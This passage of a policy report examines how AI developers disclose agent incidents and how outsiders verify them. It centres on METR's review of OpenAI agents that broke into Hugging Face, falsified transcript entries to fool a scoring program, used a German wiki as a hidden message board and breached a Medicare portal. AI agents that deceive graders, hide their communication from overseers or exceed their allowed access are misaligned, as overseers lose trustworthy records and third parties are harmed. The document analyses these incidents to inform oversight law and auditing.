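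The difference affects how far readers can trust other safety reports. A stolen answer makes one test result wrong, but an agent that has learned to fool the scoring program could corrupt many of a developer's published results.

### What the investigators could and could not examine

Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records they saw dated from July 7 or later. They couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the general terms of the work. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

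The agreed questions covered what the agents did and why, but not how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in reached, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how OpenAI investigated and responded. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out and did not check its claims. As a result, the public has only OpenAI's account of how it handled the warnings in May, June and early July, the part of the story most embarrassing to the company. OpenAI says the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers.

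The investigators also had too much material to read in six days, with about 1,300 transcripts (step-by-step records of an agent's actions and reasoning) and more than 70,000 messages and files. They therefore relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and one didn't make clear that an action it was describing was deceptive. METR didn't catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed.

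Critics wanted more detail from OpenAI both before and after it published its technical report. On July 24, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding details and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the published report omitted the instructions OpenAI had given the agents and examples of their messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference on August 5. Hugging Face's report had included lines of code and other evidence from its systems.

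METR, however, called the access "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations of this kind. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. After the investigators pointed out gaps in their data, it invited them back twice and expanded the collection from about 285 transcripts to about 1,300. OpenAI did not pay METR for the work, though it provided about $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

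METR also acknowledged that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions. But an investigator who needs a company's permission has a reason to be tactful even if unpaid, much as Gujarat's auditors had a reason to please the plants that hired them.

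### Records that the agents had falsified

A company can report in good faith and still be wrong if its AI agents have tampered with its records. In about 7% of the transcripts, METR found entries that falsified what an agent did or what happened as a result. All the examples METR found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' reasoning showed that the false entries were meant to fool the automated scoring program, not people.

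The true share is probably somewhat higher than 7%, because METR's automated search missed some cases that the investigators knew about. METR looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but could not rule it out. It thought that if any agent had completely covered its tracks, the records would probably also contain some partly successful attempts to do so.

OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But METR found the altered entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both could be right if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record, but METR believed that its transcripts were the kind of record a scoring model would read. The conflict matters because a company that thinks its logs are intact has less reason to look for other evidence.

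Suppose one of Norvane's agents copies a customer's files, but the log shows only a harmless search. Norvane's staff rely on the log and report that no files left the customer's server. An auditor who reads the same log, however thoroughly, will agree with them. A heavier penalty for false reports wouldn't change the report, because Norvane believes it is true. The customer's own server records could reveal the error, unless the agent altered those too.

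Hugging Face's records had this role in July. They could show what had reached Hugging Face's servers, though not what the agents were trying to achieve. The evidence OpenAI held was less secure. OpenAI copied the main message board on July 20, a day after agents had gained enough control over the underlying system to edit or delete messages relatively easily. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had changed the board significantly, partly because they had little reason to, but could not rule it out.

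This problem seems to be new. By June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which agents had clearly acted against a user's intentions. In five of them, an agent had taken steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection, but no agent in the 44 cases had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. The agents in July didn't erase evidence of their earlier actions either, as far as METR could tell, but they put false entries into records that investigators later used.

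### Incidents that outsiders made public

While reviewing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI soon found other cases in which agents had escaped from tests, according to CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*, which cites Reuters. Anthropic reported similar breaches around the same time. Both companies later acknowledged that their incidents had gone further than they first reported, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

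In early September, independent researchers showed that OpenAI's agents had been using a German-language programming wiki, DseWiki, as a message board since mid-May. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports more than 15,000 edits. Reuters reported that OpenAI had known about this for weeks and kept quiet while it faced criticism over Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed that it had chosen not to disclose the case because the behaviour was "similar to the ones we'd shared".

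According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI had treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security breach, which had an established disclosure procedure, and the wiki incident as another example of misalignment, for which neither OpenAI nor the industry had a reporting standard. This explanation is plausible, but similarity to known cases matters only to readers who want to learn how models behave. The people who run the wiki needed to know who was filling it with messages, and they could not learn that from an earlier report about a different incident.

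The economic theory of self-reporting suggests another explanation, that OpenAI's disclosures depended on how likely it was to be found out. By July 20, OpenAI knew that Hugging Face had one of OpenAI's server addresses in its records and had involved law enforcement, so OpenAI's role would probably have come out anyway. OpenAI disclosed that role within a day. The wiki posts were public, but nobody outside the company had yet traced them to OpenAI, so it risked less by staying silent. Two cases can't show which explanation is right, and OpenAI may have considered the break-in more serious, as most people would.

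Fortune (2026) reported on September 9 that researchers had linked OpenAI's agents to another 12 websites. One was a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where agents had made close to 30 edits between May and July to help each other with tasks. ITPro compares this activity to spam rather than hacking, but OpenAI had not told the public about it, and outsiders discovered it from public traces.

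OpenAI promised a voluntary reporting framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not have covered these events.

### Later disclosures and their delays

OpenAI published its first reports under the new framework on September 16. By October 16 it had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Far fewer were publicly known in July. These reports are evidence that the framework works at least some of the time, although OpenAI adopted it only after the wiki case became public.

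An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It is unclear whether OpenAI discovered the breach late or was slow to report it. Either way, the government couldn't look for damage from the breach for about three months.

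The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filter for dangerous requests involved a safeguard rather than an agent. Anthropic disclosed it in August, and no victim or journalist is known to have forced it to. Anthropic corrected its own report to its disadvantage, but the case also shows that an honest report can stay wrong for a long time.

The table splits each delay into the time before anyone discovered the problem and the time before the public or the affected party learned of it. Some of OpenAI's 19 cases may also appear in other rows.

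| Case | Who discovered it | Delay to discovery | Further delay to disclosure | Did an outsider change the account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, from July 11 | Hugging Face found the attack; OpenAI traced it to its own agents | About 2 days for Hugging Face, 9 for OpenAI | About 3 days for Hugging Face, 1 for OpenAI | Yes, on the motive and the altered records |
| Message boards inside OpenAI, from May 12 | An OpenAI team | About 2 weeks | About 10 weeks | No; mostly outside the investigators' scope |
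| German wiki, from mid-May | Unclear; OpenAI knew before outsiders published | Unclear | At least several weeks | Yes, researchers made it public |
| 12 more websites, including one used from May to July | Outside researchers, as far as is known | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, researchers made it public |
| Medicare portal, June | Unclear | Unclear | About 3 months in total | Unclear |
| OpenAI's 19 published cases, mostly May and June | Varied | Unclear | Several months in total for most | In some cases |
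| Anthropic's faulty filter | Apparently Anthropic | Up to 11 months | Unclear | None known |

Where the delay in discovering an incident can be separated from the delay in disclosing it, either can be longer. OpenAI took much longer to discover its role at Hugging Face than to announce it. In the message board case, one team saw the activity within weeks, but the public didn't learn of it until August. Better monitoring would have helped in the first case, and a rule about what staff must pass on and publish would have helped in the second.

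### Why these cases can't give a rate of concealment

A developer conceals an incident only if it knows about it and decides not to report it. According to Reuters, the German wiki case met this description, at least for a few weeks. The case shows that a published list can omit incidents the developer knows about, but not how often this happens.

Suppose Norvane has 20 incidents and publishes 19, while a competitor has 40 and publishes two. Anyone who counts published cases will think Norvane is more dangerous, although it has half as many incidents and is far more open. Outside researchers can't easily correct this impression. Even if they find five incidents that the competitor left out, the competitor may not have known about some of them. The other 33 may have happened on private systems, where they left nothing for researchers to find.

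The result also depends on what counts as one incident. The activity on the German wiki could be counted as a single incident, as more than 15,000 unauthorised edits, or as part of a pattern that OpenAI had already disclosed. A developer that groups its cases broadly will seem to have had fewer incidents and to have left fewer unreported.

Any count also misses recent incidents that nobody has discovered yet. One of the first cases OpenAI published in September was about eleven months old, and Anthropic's filter was faulty for just as long before anyone noticed. An incident from July 2026 that takes eleven months to come out will not appear in any list until June 2027. The average delay is therefore probably longer than the delays known so far.

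## What laws and agreements let outsiders check at AI companies

OpenAI probably broke no American reporting law when it kept quiet about its agents' messages on a German wiki. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on what frontier developers must report, but none of them sends inspectors to check. The European Union has given its regulator stronger powers. Most close checking still happens only because a developer agrees to it.

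### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anyone can check whether a company has published these documents, but not whether its staff follow the framework.

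A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the statute's text on the legal site Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the state needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. In the Hugging Face case, much of the important information came out weeks after the first accounts.

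The public can't read the reports because the California Legislature exempted them from the state's public-records law, along with developers' summaries of the risks from internal use. From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report on incidents, but it has to combine the cases and remove the names, so customers won't be able to learn from it which developer had an incident.

Members of the public can also report incidents to the office. These reports could help the state check whether developers have reported every incident, because a victim such as Hugging Face may know about one that the developer left out. The office must review developers' reports, but it only "may" review the public's.

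The attorney general enforces SB 53 and can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law provides for no routine inspections or audits. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who maintains servers and notices AI agents using one as a message board might not qualify. Other California law protects employees who report suspected legal violations, but SB 53 also protects covered employees who report a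 serious danger that breaks no law. The narrow definition could matter because employees were among the people who most often exposed fraud at large American companies, though that finding doesn't show how much legal protection encouraged them.

### Why the July hacks fell outside the law

California concluded that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports. The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

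- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Nobody is known to have been hurt in July, and nobody reported damage on that scale.

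The fourth category, which covers deception, comes closest to fitting this case, because OpenAI's agents wrote false records to fool a scoring program. But deception counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it, and the agents were taking a hacking test at the time. One could argue that a hacking test isn't designed to elicit deception, but the developer would be the first to decide, since it chooses whether to file a report.

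The threshold excludes most near misses, which are often the most useful warnings. Under a similar rule, United would not have had to report its near miss at Dulles in 1974, six weeks before the TWA crash.

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, then wrote the narrower SB 53. Early drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update its definitions, but the final version leaves this to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The state therefore can't quickly widen the law's scope when a new kind of incident appears.

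### What California has added and what it may add

Newsom has since signed two laws about auditors, neither of which requires a developer to hire one. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that SB 813 creates a class of state-approved verifiers. A developer sued over harm from its AI can cite its use of a verifier in its defence, though the court need not treat this as conclusive. The state must set criteria for the verifiers by May 2027. The other law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register and meet independence standards from 2029.

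In September 2026, California Governor Newsom ordered officials to recommend stronger AI safety rules, and they published their proposals on November 18. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists requirements to report more kinds of incidents, safety standards set by the state, and independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. The state could also order a dangerous model shut down and limit the use of AI to design its successors. These recommendations are not law. Mandatory independent testing would give outsiders their own evidence about a model, but wider incident reporting would still rely on developers to disclose what they know.

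The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published its own advice that month in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), which describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the government verifies what they say. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047.

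Singer and colleagues urge California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also identify early decisions that will affect how well the law works: which companies it covers, how detailed frameworks must be, and how officials sort incident reports by urgency. More detailed frameworks would make it easier to tell whether a company had broken its promises. Without sorting, officials could overlook an urgent report, as the EPA's inspector general warned about self-disclosures.

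Under SB 53 as it stands, the state receives reports but has no routine way to test them, so the law does more to support trust than verification. The Carnegie report's contributors know the subject well, but some have a stake in it. One works for the evaluator Transluce, which might get more work if California required evaluations. Since contributing, another has joined Anthropic, and a third has joined the California office that receives the incident reports.

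### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied much of SB 53, including its thresholds for which companies are covered, its definition of catastrophic risk and its 24-hour rule for imminent danger. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The states disagree about what else to require.

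New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that incident reports are exempt from the public-records law, as in California. The final version also dropped earlier drafts' provisions for outside audits and whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

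New York is still hiring people to run the system. Its new AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require outside audits. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The act gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under it. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor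 must describe any material departures from the rules and explain how it reached its conclusions.

One weakness of the audit as a check on self-reports is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as polluting plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The Gujarat evidence may not fully apply, because a well-known AI auditor has more of a reputation to protect.

The act also doesn't clearly require anyone to check whether a developer failed to report an incident. It limits the audit to the section on frameworks, transparency reports and false statements, although law firms describe the audit as covering the whole act. The duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor would probably still look at the developer's procedures for handling incidents, since the framework must describe them.

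Finally, the state receives only a copy of the audit that the developer has redacted. The developer may remove trade secrets, material whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything another law forbids it to release, but it must explain each removal as far as secrecy allows. To read the rest, the attorney general would probably need to open an investigation.

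The audit tests whether a developer keeps its own promises, not whether its safeguards are good enough. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, defends this modest aim on the grounds that experts still disagree about how to measure safety, but adds that the audits will need concrete frameworks to work. If Norvane promises to test for cyber risk "where appropriate", it can skip the test and still pass the audit.

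### Europe and Washington

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator more power than any of the three state laws. Its strictest duties apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer. If the documents are insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for access to the source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers.

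Developers can show that they comply with EU law by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. The code gives them two to fifteen days to make a first report on a serious incident, depending on the harm, with five days for a cybersecurity breach. Unlike the American laws, it also calls for updates while an incident continues and a final report once it is over. The code calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models unless the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

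This system might not have covered the July attack either. The AI Act doesn't apply to research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, and the main model in the attack was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. An incident can therefore damage another company and still fall outside the rules, depending on which model caused it.

The United States has no federal law like these. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Proposals in Congress include a framework by Senator Maria Cantwell. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that a federal law would help only if it replaced the states' rules, because differing state laws are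 costly and confusing.

Complying with the different state laws may be easier than this suggests. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects companies that already comply in California and New York to need only modest changes for Illinois, apart from the audit. California and Illinois also let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's own. California only requires the federal rule to be as strict as its own on incident reporting, while Illinois also requires equivalent audits. A federal law without audits would therefore not replace the Illinois audit unless Congress expressly overrode the state law.

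### Leniency, internal audits and independent checks

Other industries have used three measures to get better self-reports: reduced penalties for firms that disclose promptly, legal protection for internal audits, and independent checks on a sample of records. The table shows to what extent each AI law includes them.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
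| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2–15 days under the voluntary code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Reduced penalty for prompt disclosure | None specified | None specified | None specified | None specified |
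| Protection for internal audits | No audit privilege; incident reports exempt from public-records requests | No audit privilege; incident reports exempt from public-records requests | No audit privilege; incident reports and audit papers held by the state exempt from public-records requests | No audit privilege; regulators must keep confidential information secret |
| Independent checks | No routine checks | No routine checks | Yearly audit by a firm the developer hires | Commission can demand documents and evaluate models, but need not do so regularly |

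None of the laws guarantees a lower penalty for a developer that reports its own violation, although the state laws tie penalties to the severity of the violation, which gives officials some room for leniency. The lack of a guarantee matters most when a company has already missed a deadline. If Norvane discovers on day ten that it should have reported an incident within 72 hours, it would prove its own violation by reporting the incident, but might face no penalty if it stayed silent.

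Whether a discount would help depends on the size of the fine. In the earlier example, bad news would cost Norvane $10 million in business and the chance of discovery was 10%. California's maximum fine of $1 million was so small that even waiving it entirely would not make reporting worthwhile. If Norvane instead had a worldwide turnover of $10 billion and faced the EU's maximum fine of $300 million, silence would cost it $31 million on average. It would then gain by reporting if it expected a fine of less than $21 million. A promise of leniency could therefore persuade it to report in Europe, but California would first need larger penalties or a better chance of finding violations.

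In pollution enforcement, firms that used the EPA's Audit Policy mostly disclosed missing paperwork, which suggests that leniency alone would mainly lead firms to report minor violations. This may be a poor guide to AI, because a discount for AI developers could cover a larger share of the fine than the EPA's did. A frontier developer also attracts far more press attention than a typical factory, so it may be more likely to be caught.

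The lack of audit privilege seems to be a smaller gap. State privilege laws did not measurably increase disclosure under the Audit Policy, though they may have encouraged internal audits. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched for other cases and found several, even though it had no such privilege. But it was under intense scrutiny at the time, and a developer that nobody suspects might be more reluctant to create a record of its own failures.

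The exemptions from public-records law stop a journalist from obtaining an incident report, but they don't stop a court from ordering a developer to hand over its internal documents. They may encourage frank reports to the state while leaving outside researchers with fewer records to compare.

Evidence from other industries is stronger for independent checks. In Norway, officials who visited importers found far more violators than self-audits did. But an inspector at an AI company would often have to rely on logs produced by the company or even its agents, whereas an official can read the label on a box of toys directly. Inspections would therefore be most useful at first for checking simple facts, such as whether a test took place or a filter was running.

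Among the states, Illinois comes closest to requiring sampling, but its act doesn't specify how many records an auditor must examine or who selects them. A clean result means very little if Norvane picks the sessions, whereas one from a random sample would let the auditor estimate an upper limit on the number of bad sessions. The act refers auditors to "generally accepted auditing standards", but these don't yet exist for AI safety.

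### Access that developers grant voluntarily

Because the laws require so little checking, outsiders have learned most from agreements with the developers. Under some agreements, a reviewer reads only what the company has written, as METR did in October when it reviewed Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic has also given METR access more like an employee's, which makes it easier for an evaluator to find documents that nobody thought, or wanted, to show it. OpenAI has similarly agreed to have four evaluators work inside the company.

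Access is of limited use to the public unless the evaluator can publish its findings. METR's agreements have given companies powers ranging from choosing which of their unpublished evidence became public to vetoing a whole review.

The Illinois law is stricter, because a developer can redact only on the listed grounds and must describe the kind of information it removed. A voluntary agreement could adopt the same rule. Readers would be told whether a missing passage concerned, for example, a security flaw or a trade secret, but they would still have to trust the developer's description.

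SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be a meaningful check on the company.

METR works unpaid but depends on companies for access, and it has acknowledged that this affected some of its drafting at OpenAI. Its published criticism of Anthropic's risk reports shows that it is willing to embarrass a company that gives it access. It is still unclear what METR would have written if it had a legal right to return.

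METR's largest study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people about 11 weeks. That was enough to examine one question closely, but monitoring a company continuously would take far more staff. Government regulators don't necessarily have more people, as New York's office shows.

The complaint about METR's lack of authority is the hardest to answer. METR can't demand a document, fine a company or delay a release. It can persuade, and Anthropic has corrected its reports in response to METR's comments. But persuasion works best on companies that already care about the evaluator's opinion. METR may be a useful check on Anthropic, but a developer that doesn't care about its opinion can refuse to take part.

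### Four levels of assurance

The word "audit" can describe both a review of a single report and one that takes months inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show the difference. The higher the level, the more confidence readers can place in the auditor's conclusions.

At the first level, an auditor examines particular AI systems for a limited time and sees some non-public information, but still relies considerably on what the company says. At the second level, the auditor has more access, relies less on the company's word and looks more broadly at how the company manages risk. At the third and fourth levels, the auditor must be able to rule out serious deception by the company. The fourth level would need continuous verification and would be reliable enough for an international treaty.

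Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They judge the third and fourth not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. One reason is that an auditor who wants to rule out deception needs records that nobody could have altered. In the July attack, OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own records.

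METR's review of Anthropic's August report resembles the first level, while its November study, which used interviews and internal data, was closer to the second. Neither could have ruled out a determined attempt by Anthropic to mislead METR. There is no sign of such an attempt, but METR's agreement with a risk rating rests partly on trust in the information Anthropic supplied.

The levels rate the quality of an audit's evidence, not the safety of the company, so a second-level audit could find worse safeguards than a first-level one. The Illinois auditor may see a great deal of confidential material but has to answer only a narrow question about compliance, so extensive access doesn't guarantee a broad assessment.

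### What verification costs

People with the right skills may be the scarcest resource. Latham & Watkins notes that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence from the developers. The Illinois act could shrink the pool further because it bans any financial interest between auditor and developer. It doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether free use of a company's models, which METR received, would count.

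The workforce needed would be small for an industry of this size, though. METR's study of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. Repeating it once at each of the twelve companies with published frameworks would take about 340 person-weeks, or roughly seven people working for a year. Answering ten such questions at every company would take about 70 people working for a year. However, those people would need skills that developers also want and can pay more for.

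Verification can also expose trade secrets. An auditor who learns how a company trains its models could pass that on to a competitor, by accident or in a later job. Letting an auditor read the material in private is still safer than publishing it, but the public then has to trust the auditor. That is easier if a second auditor can check the first one's work.

Giving outsiders access also creates security risks. Model weights are valuable to thieves, and a list of requests that get past a model's safeguards is useful to attackers. Each additional person with access could leak this information. Illinois therefore lets developers require auditors to work on the premises and limit their copying and note-taking. But auditors who can't keep notes will find it harder to compare records from different weeks or defend a finding that the company disputes. Auditors can avoid some of this risk by testing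 a model through a secure connection without holding a copy of it.

False assurance is the easiest drawback of audits to overlook. Suppose Norvane's auditor truthfully certifies that the company "substantially complied" with its framework. Customers may take this to mean that Norvane's models are safe, even though the framework was vague and nobody tested the safeguards. They might then take fewer precautions than if there had been no audit. Similarly, Enron's accounts were probably more convincing because an auditor had approved them.

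A clear statement of what the auditor did can reduce this danger. The Illinois report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information it reviewed, and an assurance level would make that quicker to understand. But most people will see only the company's own summary of the audit, which the act also requires and which is another self-report.
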